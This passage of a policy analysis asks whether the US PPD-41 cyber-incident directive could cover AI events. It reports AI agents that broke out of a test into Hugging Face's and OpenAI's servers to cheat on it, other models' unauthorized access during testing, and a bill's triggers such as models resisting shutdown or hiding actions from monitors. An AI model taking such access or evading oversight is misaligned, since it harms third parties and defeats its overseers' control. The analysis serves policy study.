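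CIRCIA's reporting rule was still not in force, so the government depended on companies to volunteer information. One of the laws that encourages them to do so, the 2015 information-sharing law, was about to expire. Congress had revived it after it lapsed the year before, but only until December 2026. In early November, three dozen business groups urged lawmakers to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). As of December 5, no renewal appears to be public.

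A lapse would make a Cyber UCG less useful, though it would not affect PPD-41 itself. Companies in the group contribute information voluntarily, and Constantin expects that without the law, the companies' lawyers would get a veto over what they share.

### December: weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and leaves out the methods. The companies told the US government before announcing the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

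On December 2, the NSA had already urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though it too saw no immediate threat. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times, as recounted by Bloomingbit in December, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

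### No publicly known Cyber UCG

No official appears to have announced or ruled out a Cyber UCG for Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face break-in, the later breakouts or the cryptographic weaknesses. In 2024, officials kept quiet about the Cyber UCG for Salt Typhoon, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no group was formed.

The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence for Hugging Face than for the other events. In 2024, an announcement might have helped Chinese spies hide. By July 21, 2026, the attacker was a known American company that was already cooperating with its victim, so an announcement would have tipped off nobody. When the government formed the SolarWinds group in 2020, the lead agencies announced that it would "coordinate a whole-of-government response to this significant cyber incident", as Defense Daily's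 *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack* reported. All three confirmed groups formed within two weeks of the incident becoming public, which for Hugging Face would have been by July 30, so most likely no group formed.

The cryptographic weaknesses are too recent to judge in this way. The public heard about them on December 5, though officials had known for longer.

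The White House still uses the language of coordination, as in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in late November. That effort includes modernizing federal systems, which is a long-term program rather than a response to one incident.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in significant?

The break-in meets every part of PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident. It was an event that happened through a computer network, and it actually jeopardized Hugging Face's systems, because the agents controlled some of its servers. It harmed the confidentiality of the company's data and the integrity of its servers. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so the break-in counts even though the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

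Whether it was likely to do demonstrable harm to any of the six listed interests, and so was significant, is much harder to say.

| Interest | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| National security | At first, the unknown attacker could have been a foreign state | It was an American company's test |
| Foreign relations | European leaders discussed rogue agents that fall | No known dispute with the United States |
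| Economy | Other companies build on models from the platform | Public models appear untouched |
| Public confidence | Lawmakers of both parties were alarmed | Alarm in Congress is not proof that the public lost confidence |
| Civil liberties | Agents reached some private data | The amount was limited |
| Public health and safety | None apparent | No effect on people's safety |

The appropriate rating depends largely on the date. On July 16, a rating of level 3 would have been defensible. Officials could have known by then that an autonomous attacker of unknown origin had been inside a platform whose models run in many other companies' products, but not the attack's purpose or whether the attacker would return. If the attacker had planted malicious code in a popular model, the damage could have spread much as it did from SolarWinds. Hugging Face had found no sign of this, but it was still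 completing its assessment.

Level 2 fits the incident as of July 21 better than a higher level, which would have been hard to defend by then. Officials knew who was responsible, the agents had stopped, and the remaining damage fell mostly on two companies, whose losses alone do not count toward a higher level.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. That is a strong reason to prepare, but it does not make the incident significant under PPD-41, because the threshold depends on the harm the incident itself is likely to cause.

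The best argument for the other side is that PPD-41 also covers groups of related incidents. The intrusions at Hugging Face, four other services and OpenAI were clearly related, since the same test produced them. If officials also counted the breakouts that other developers disclosed later, the group would look much more like a national problem. But those breakouts involved different agents, and PPD-41 does not specify whether similar behavior is enough to make incidents "related".

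A Cyber UCG could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about a weekend. The fastest known group took two days to form after CISA's first order. A group could more plausibly have helped in the days that followed. From July 13 to July 19, OpenAI's agents were working their way into the company's network while Hugging Face tried to find out who had attacked it. A group that brought the large AI developers together on July 16 could have asked each of them to check its own agents. OpenAI might then have found the activity before its agents gained administrator access to the research cluster. This is speculation, but checking its logs would have taken each company little effort.

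The directive's division of labor would also have caused problems. As leader of the threat response, the FBI would have had to investigate OpenAI, which was also a victim of its own AI agents and had the knowledge the group needed most. OpenAI's lawyers might well have advised it to stay away from the group.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have broken a federal law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or consumer protection rules can hold developers liable for what their agents do. Most offenses under the hacking law require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computer systems,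 but it does not settle the case of a company whose agents break in unprompted. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to a November report in the Los Angeles Times.

### Do the cryptographic weaknesses count?

The cryptographic weaknesses are a mathematical discovery by two companies, and no one is known to have used them in an attack. The first half of PPD-41's definition covers events that jeopardize a system through a network, so it does not cover this discovery.

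The vulnerability clause might cover this flaw, even though the clause refers to flaws in a system and this one lies in an algorithm. An algorithm protects something only when it is built into a system, and a weak algorithm weakens every system that relies on it. It would make little sense for the clause to cover a flaw in one hospital's software but not a flaw in the mathematics that every hospital uses.

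A threat source must also be able to exploit the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI are making this harder by withholding their methods, but they found their weaknesses separately, so a third developer or a foreign intelligence service might find them too. The discovery therefore probably counts as a cyber incident.

Whether this counts as a significant cyber incident again depends on the word "likely". The companies and the British agency agree that there is no immediate threat, but PPD-41 sets no time limit within which the harm must occur, and organizations usually take years to replace cryptography. A foreign service may also have stored encrypted American messages to read later, and new algorithms cannot protect messages it has already copied. If the weaknesses affect that kind of encryption, harm to national security could be likely even if it is not immediate. The NSA's advice to its most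 sensitive networks suggests that officials take the possibility seriously.

The requirement that harm be "demonstrable" is less of an obstacle, because the two companies have briefed the government and officials can examine the evidence privately. The fall in Bitcoin's price is the only visible economic harm so far, and one day's market reaction is weak evidence of harm to the national economy.

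Only officials who have seen the findings can say whether the weaknesses cross the threshold, because the answer depends on which algorithms are weak and how much computing power an attack would need. The potential harm is far greater than at Hugging Face, so officials could call this a significant incident with a much less strained reading of the list of interests. But the White House faced a similar choice in April 2021, when Microsoft fixed new Exchange flaws, and decided to wait for signs of greater harm.

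### The routes to a group

| Route | Hugging Face break-in | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A White House committee orders a group | Open if officials found the incident significant | Open on the same condition |
| Two agencies request a group | Open on the same condition; the FBI already knew of the attack | Open on the same condition; the NSA and the Commerce Department are obvious candidates |
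| A listed infrastructure operator is affected | Open only if Hugging Face or another victim was on the confidential list | Probably open, since listed banks and power companies are likely to use the weak algorithms |

The mandatory route probably did not apply when AI agents took over a company's servers, yet it might apply to a newly discovered weakness that no one has exploited. Officials would have to call the discovery significant and accept that the weakness "affects" the companies that rely on the vulnerable system.

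Hugging Face was probably not on the list, because the 2013 order that created the list bars the Secretary of Homeland Security from including commercial information technology products. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report recommending that the government make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. This would give AI companies access to more federal services, but would not by itself put any of them on the list.

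The agencies that lead a Cyber UCG would also be an awkward fit for the cryptographic weaknesses. There is no attacker for the FBI to investigate, and most of the work would be replacing algorithms across the economy. CISA could help with that, but the Commerce Department sets the federal cryptographic standards and the NSA advises the most sensitive networks. Both could join the group but would not lead it. The clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 may be a more natural place to start, because it includes the NSA and CISA and needs no finding of significance. However, it was designed for software flaws, most of which a vendor can fix with an update.

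### What officials and witnesses made of the year

Administration officials mostly concluded that the government should work more closely with companies without regulating them heavily. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross warned against overregulation in October and called for deeper collaboration to protect infrastructure and compete with China. The November discussion went a little further by considering a national standard for reporting safety incidents, under which developers would at least know what the government expects them to report.

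Some security specialists thought the existing approach to cyberattacks was adequate for AI incidents. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) quoted one who described an agent as "just a fast hacker at the end of the day". David Weston of Microsoft said that defending against such attacks still depended on basic security practices. This advice is useful to potential victims but less so to officials, because coordination groups are slow and because an AI agent, unlike an ordinary hacker, has an operator who can shut it down.

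OpenAI's lesson was to set a deadline. For its most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. PPD-41 has no such default. A government could hardly decide in half an hour whether an incident is likely to harm the nation, but it could require a coordination group to form after a fixed time unless someone shows that the group is unnecessary.

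In December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit, testified before two House Oversight subcommittees. In his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he used three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the problems facing cybersecurity, according to the institute's summary. The outage is relevant because PPD-41 also covers failures that no attacker caused. Leiserson said that "we need Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions". Congress had two early chances to provide it that month, because the 2015 information-sharing law was about to expire and the White House's proposal to cut CISA's staff by about a quarter needed lawmakers' approval.

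## Late 2026: could the model cover AI events?

PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident has two parts. The first describes the kind of event covered, entirely in terms of computers, and the second describes the harm that makes an event significant, without mentioning computers. Someone adapting the directive for AI can therefore replace the first part and keep the second. The rules about who responds, and with what powers, are harder to reuse.

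### The parts that carry over

The list of harms needs no changes because its six interests cover nearly everything people fear from AI, from attacks on the power grid to an epidemic. The word "likely" still lets officials act before the damage is done, but they will probably predict harm from AI less accurately. Cyber officials have seen thousands of intrusions and know roughly how they develop, but nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted outbreaks.

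PPD-41's clause on related incidents could be more useful for AI than it has been for cyberattacks. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works for one customer may work for thousands. Different developers' models can also fail in similar ways. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, noted that Google's Gemini had gained unauthorized access to three real companies during testing, after similar disclosures about models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. PPD-41 doesn't define "related", but an AI version could count events as related if they involve the same model, the same method of bypassing safeguards or the same kind of failure in several developers' models. Only the last category, which is also the loosest, would cover the incidents involving all four developers.

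Having several ways to form a group makes even more sense for AI, since nobody can predict which department will notice a problem first. HHS is not on the annex's list of usual CRG members, but as the department responsible for the health sector, it could join another agency in requesting a group. CAISI would probably have to go through the Commerce Department, its parent.

The automatic route would need a new list, because the existing one names infrastructure operators and excludes commercial information technology products. The White House could use the "covered frontier models" that officials designate under Executive Order 14409. A group would then have to form whenever a significant event involved one of those models. But outsiders could not check whether the White House had followed the rule. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials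 finished their voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

PPD-41's separate lines of effort also carry over. In most AI events, someone has to stop whatever is causing the harm, help the people or organizations affected, and combine the information. An additional job is to work out what the model did and contain it. PPD-41 offers a precedent for adding a line of effort, since a federal agency that is attacked has a fourth one for managing its own affairs.

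### The parts that do not

The network requirement is the most obvious problem, but it is also the easiest to fix.

The FBI's role leading the threat response is harder to adapt. After an accident there is nobody to pursue, and sending the FBI first could slow the response. Engineers who would readily explain a fault to a safety inspector may want a lawyer present before explaining it to an FBI agent. An AI version could give the FBI the lead only when there are signs of a crime or a foreign government's involvement.

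PPD-41 also assumes that the affected entity is a victim, so responders generally let it decide how to warn others. But an AI developer may be the source of the harm, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If officials deferred to the developer in such a case, the company with the most to hide would largely decide how others were warned. Officials would still need the developer's help, because it has the records of what the model did and may be the only one able to turn the model off.

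Oil spills raise the same difficulty. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, BP worked inside the unified command that ran the response, while the Coast Guard had legal power to direct the cleanup. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over how much oil was leaking. An AI group could include the developer, but the other members should check what it tells them and be able to warn the public without its agreement.

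There is also no obvious lead agency. CAISI knows the most about testing models and has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has roughly 30 staff and has received a total of about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). An office of that size can advise on a national response but could hardly run one.

The last thing missing is the power to make a company pause or restrict a model. A Cyber UCG mostly doesn't need such power because the victim of a cyberattack usually wants the attack to stop as much as the government does, but an AI developer with millions of paying customers may want to keep its model running.

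### A definition without the network

A minimal redraft might read as follows:

> An AI event is an occurrence in which an AI system's misuse, failure, theft, capability or autonomous action causes or threatens serious harm. It is significant if, alone or together with related AI events, it is likely to do demonstrable harm to any of the six interests PPD-41 lists.

The first sentence is very broad, since almost any capable model threatens something, so the second has to do most of the filtering.

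The redraft would also require officials to connect the harm to an AI system before forming a coordination group, whereas under PPD-41 they can form a Cyber UCG without knowing who or what caused an incident. Doctors treating the first patients in an outbreak would have no reason to suspect a chatbot. Adding "or may have caused" to the redraft's first sentence would let officials act on a reasonable suspicion.

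Many events would meet both definitions, and two rival groups would be worse than one. PPD-41's annex already solves this problem by combining the groups when a cyberattack has physical effects.

### Four invented events

**Stolen weights.** An AI company discovers that someone has spent three weeks copying the weights of its best unreleased model to servers abroad. The model is very good at breaking into industrial control systems. This is a cyber incident under PPD-41 and almost certainly a significant one, so the redraft would matter only if the thief had carried the weights out of the building on a storage device. The FBI would lead the search for the thief. But repairing the company's network would not undo the harm, because the thief could keep using the model. CISA would need to concentrate on the utilities the model could attack, and CAISI would advise on the model's capabilities.

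**A dangerous capability.** Testers at another company find that a new model can guide someone with ordinary chemistry training through making a nerve agent. Only 12 employees can use the model, and it has no internet connection. PPD-41 does not apply. Under the redraft this is an AI event, but probably not a significant one, because harm is unlikely while the model stays contained. Officials could instead ask whether harm would be likely if the model were no longer contained. That test would cover this case, but it would also cover so many other models that the group might never stand down.

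A confidential report to CAISI would be a better response, if the company made one. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and, in remarks the institute published, called for mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

**Help with a pathogen.** A man uses a chatbot to help him make a dangerous virus, and hospitals in two cities begin treating patients with an infection doctors can't identify. PPD-41 would not apply however many people died, because no computer is in danger. The redraft would apply as soon as officials suspected that AI had helped. HHS would lead the medical response and the FBI the criminal investigation, as they would without any AI directive. The AI group would have a smaller but possibly urgent job. It could ask the developer for the man's conversations, which might reveal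 what he had made, and ask other developers to look for similar requests.

**A faulty update.** A software company updates a model that recommends drug doses in 140 hospitals. The new version recommends doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys, and nobody notices for three days. PPD-41 might apply, since the update arrived through a network and the definition doesn't require an attacker. But the computers kept working and nobody tampered with them, so officials would have to make the defensible but strained argument that bad recommendations jeopardize the "integrity" of patients' records. The redraft covers the event without that argument. HHS would lead, and its Food and Drug Administration can already order recalls of dangerous medical devices, although Congress has exempted some software that only advises doctors.

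| Event | Under PPD-41 | Under the redraft | Likely lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Significant | Significant | FBI, with CISA protecting possible targets |
| Dangerous capability | Not a cyber incident | AI event, probably not significant | CAISI |
| Help with a pathogen | Not a cyber incident | Significant | HHS for the outbreak, FBI for the crime |
| Faulty update | Arguable | Significant | HHS |

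The redraft fixes the pathogen case and removes the doubt about the hospital update, but it does not produce a standard set of leads. An AI directive would therefore have to assign a lead for each kind of event and name someone who could quickly choose a lead for events that fit no category.

### What the emergency laws could add

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 mainly sets out a procedure. A president who declares an emergency under it can use special powers in other laws, but must specify which ones. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner only with a resolution that the president can veto. The act doesn't define an emergency, so a president could declare one over any of the four events. Finding a useful power to activate would be harder, because Congress didn't have AI models in mind when it wrote those other laws.

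The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze foreign property and block transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Obama used it in 2015 to authorize sanctions on foreign hackers. The act would suit the stolen weights if a foreign government or company had them, but not the hospital update. It also exempts informational materials, and Rasser reports that a lawsuit over export restrictions on AI models has raised that exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had based on emergency powers. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize actions of great economic or political importance, was central to that decision.

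The definition of national defense in the Defense Production Act of 1950, quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. The act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', which could speed up the supply of medicines in the pathogen case. It also lets companies make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law, and AI developers could use one to plan a joint defense against a jailbreak.

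According to Lawfare, President Biden used the act to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights, under an order that has since been rescinded. But Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt in *Kicking the Tires* that the act could force a company to submit a model for government testing. Most of the act's powers concern making or disclosing things, whereas a pause requires a company to stop. Congress had last extended the act only through September 2026, so a plan that relied on it would also depend on regular renewals.

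CISA's emergency directives are faster than any of these and need no declaration. The agency can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect or repair systems that face a serious security threat. If an AI agent began stealing data from federal networks, CISA could order agencies to remove it the same day. The directives do not bind companies, states, the military or intelligence agencies. They also concern information security, so they would be a poor fit for the dosing error even if it happened in a federal veterans' hospital. In November, DiMolfetta reported that lawmakers were proposing separate safeguards for federal agencies' AI agents.

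None of the four clearly lets officials order an American company to pause a model that is hurting Americans.

### June's improvised off switch

Export controls stopped two models in June 2026 without any declaration of emergency. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company withdrew both models worldwide within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

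Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal authority plausible but uncertain. Export rules fit model weights well, but ordinary users of an online model never receive its weights, and the government has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law was inadequate.

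The facts were also in dispute. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor flaws, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could detect. No standard process existed for an independent body to decide who was right.

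The order worked quickly, but it cut off customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. An export control on the models could also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix them. A coordination group could have asked CAISI to test the jailbreak first, then told Commerce whether a smaller restriction would be enough.

### Declarations that release money

Disaster and public health declarations do more than bring officials together, because Congress decided in advance what each would release.

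| Decision | Who makes it | What it can release |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or emergency declaration | President, usually at a governor's request | Federal aid to states and, in major disasters, to households |
| Public health emergency | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Grants and temporary staff; with a presidential declaration, waivers of some hospital rules |
| Significant incident declaration | Secretary of Homeland Security | Money from CISA's response fund |
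| Finding of significance under PPD-41 | No named official | No money or powers; agencies can form a Cyber UCG |

The law defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An emergency can be any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives or protect property. Trump declared both for COVID-19 in 2020. A public health emergency can cover dangers other than infectious disease, and it lasts 90 days unless the health secretary renews it.

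The pathogen would justify a public health emergency whether or not AI had helped to make it. The Secretary could probably declare one over the hospital update too, if enough patients were at risk. A new AI declaration would add little in either case.

For the stolen weights and the nerve agent test, officials mainly need to know what the model can do, and they may need authority over a company that disagrees with them. A fund might seem more useful in these cases because nobody has been hurt yet and the older declarations don't fit, but money is not the main thing missing. The unused cyber fund is another reason to be cautious about creating a fund before deciding what it is for.

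### Reading PPD-41 broadly

The White House has three main options, and the quickest is to stretch the directive's existing wording. Officials could treat the hospital update as a threat to the integrity of data and apply the vulnerability clause to software flaws that a model discovers. They could start immediately, using agencies that already know the procedure.

Ball and Frazier also read the 2021 law on significant incident declarations broadly. They argued that the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. If CAISI's voluntary tests showed that such a release was coming, CISA could use its fund to help states, local governments and companies strengthen their defenses. Their example is a model released days before an election, when local officials would have little time to protect their systems.

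Helping likely victims before an attack is a good use of the money, but the legal argument has a weak point. The law covers only a "specific" incident that is in some way unauthorized, and a company is normally entitled to release its own model. The later attacks would count, but nobody could specify them on the day of the release.

Even a broad reading of PPD-41 cannot cover the pathogen. Stretching definitions also sets a precedent that officials with worse motives could use. Anthropic wanted to restrict how its models could be used, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The export order came three months later, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, though his argument does not depend on it. Such suspicions are hard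 to disprove when a power is vaguely defined, whatever the actual motive.

This worry applies much more strongly to laws that can close a product than to PPD-41.

### Adding an AI annex

A president could also sign an AI annex to PPD-41. It would have to amend the directive's definition as well as add procedures, because an annex that merely explained how to handle cyber incidents would still exclude the pathogen. A useful one would:

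- adopt a definition like the redraft above;
- assign a lead agency for each kind of event;
- give CAISI a seat on the group;
- invite the developer to take part without letting it control public warnings;
- require a named official to decide within a day whether an event is significant, and to record the reasons.

This would be cheap, and the agencies could use people they already trained for a Cyber UCG. It would also be hard to abuse. A president who formed an AI group for political reasons could waste officials' time and embarrass a company, but could not use the annex to shut down its models.

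The main objection is that the group, lacking powers, might only appear to act. Cilluffo and Sellers made this point about Trump's plans for an AI czar and an "AI Force", warning that a new organization "will accomplish little without clear objectives, authorities and accountability". They wanted designated authorities to be able to limit or suspend risky AI development until independently reviewed evidence supported going ahead.

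Their warning is fair. If a developer refuses to pause a dangerous model, a group can meet every day without changing anything, and officials can still cite the meetings as evidence that they are dealing with the problem. By November the government already had a clearinghouse and a task force, so one more body could easily mean more meetings of the same people.

But coordination would help in most of the four events. In the pathogen case, HHS and the FBI have plenty of authority and mainly lack the developer's records. After the theft, warning utilities would matter more than ordering anyone to act. The annex could require every group to report to Congress on what it asked companies to do and whether they did it, which would make it easier to spot coordination that achieves nothing.

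### Writing a new directive or a statute

A new presidential directive could cover every AI event without adding biological emergencies to a document about cyber incidents. It would still create no powers, so in practice it would be a better-organized version of the annex. Congress would have to pass a law to create new powers.

One bill would cover AI events. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft text would require large developers to keep the technical ability to suspend or shut down their most expensive models (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company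 that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. These tests are more concrete than PPD-41's, but they apply later, because the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred".

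The bill would also do little in the four invented events. It would not cover the theft. It excludes structured testing, so it would not cover the nerve agent result either. The pathogen might qualify after ten deaths, if the Secretary decided that the chatbot's help was unintended conduct and had caused the deaths. The hospital update could qualify at the same scale of harm, but only if the developer and its model were large enough.

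The testing exclusion is a particular weakness after the Hugging Face incident. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which is unlikely to cover agents that had reached another company's servers. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the term includes a breakout during a test.

Rasser proposed a broader system in which a new agency would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. In an acute emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, such as a reported jailbreak, before it could impose a temporary order. It would then have to give the company a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring, while more serious problems could lead to restricted access.

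The two proposals also differ in what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. Under Rasser's plan, an order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. His default protects better against misuse, because officials could not keep a product off the market by doing nothing. The bill does allow an appeal to a federal court.

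Many people in government oppose binding rules of this kind. In 2025, as Egan and colleagues recall, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". In September 2026, Starks reported that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson favored voluntary measures. The June shutdown lends their concern some support. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability, and Rasser expects unpredictable interruptions to push customers toward cheaper Chinese models.

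Egan and colleagues reply that an AI disaster could provoke a backlash of its own, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did against nuclear power. Nobody can say which danger is greater, but the comparison weakens the idea that doing nothing is the safe choice for the industry.

The voluntary approach had also become less voluntary in practice. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the administration sent its export letter ten days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A statute with published standards, short deadlines and court review could leave developers freer than this arrangement did.

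A president could sign an annex first and then ask Congress for a narrow power to restrict models. The annex would be useful even if Congress never acted, and officials would learn from the first few groups where they lacked authority. Any new power should include steps short of a shutdown. In the hospital case, ordering a return to the previous version of the model would make more sense than switching it off, which would leave 140 hospitals without a tool their staff had come to rely on.
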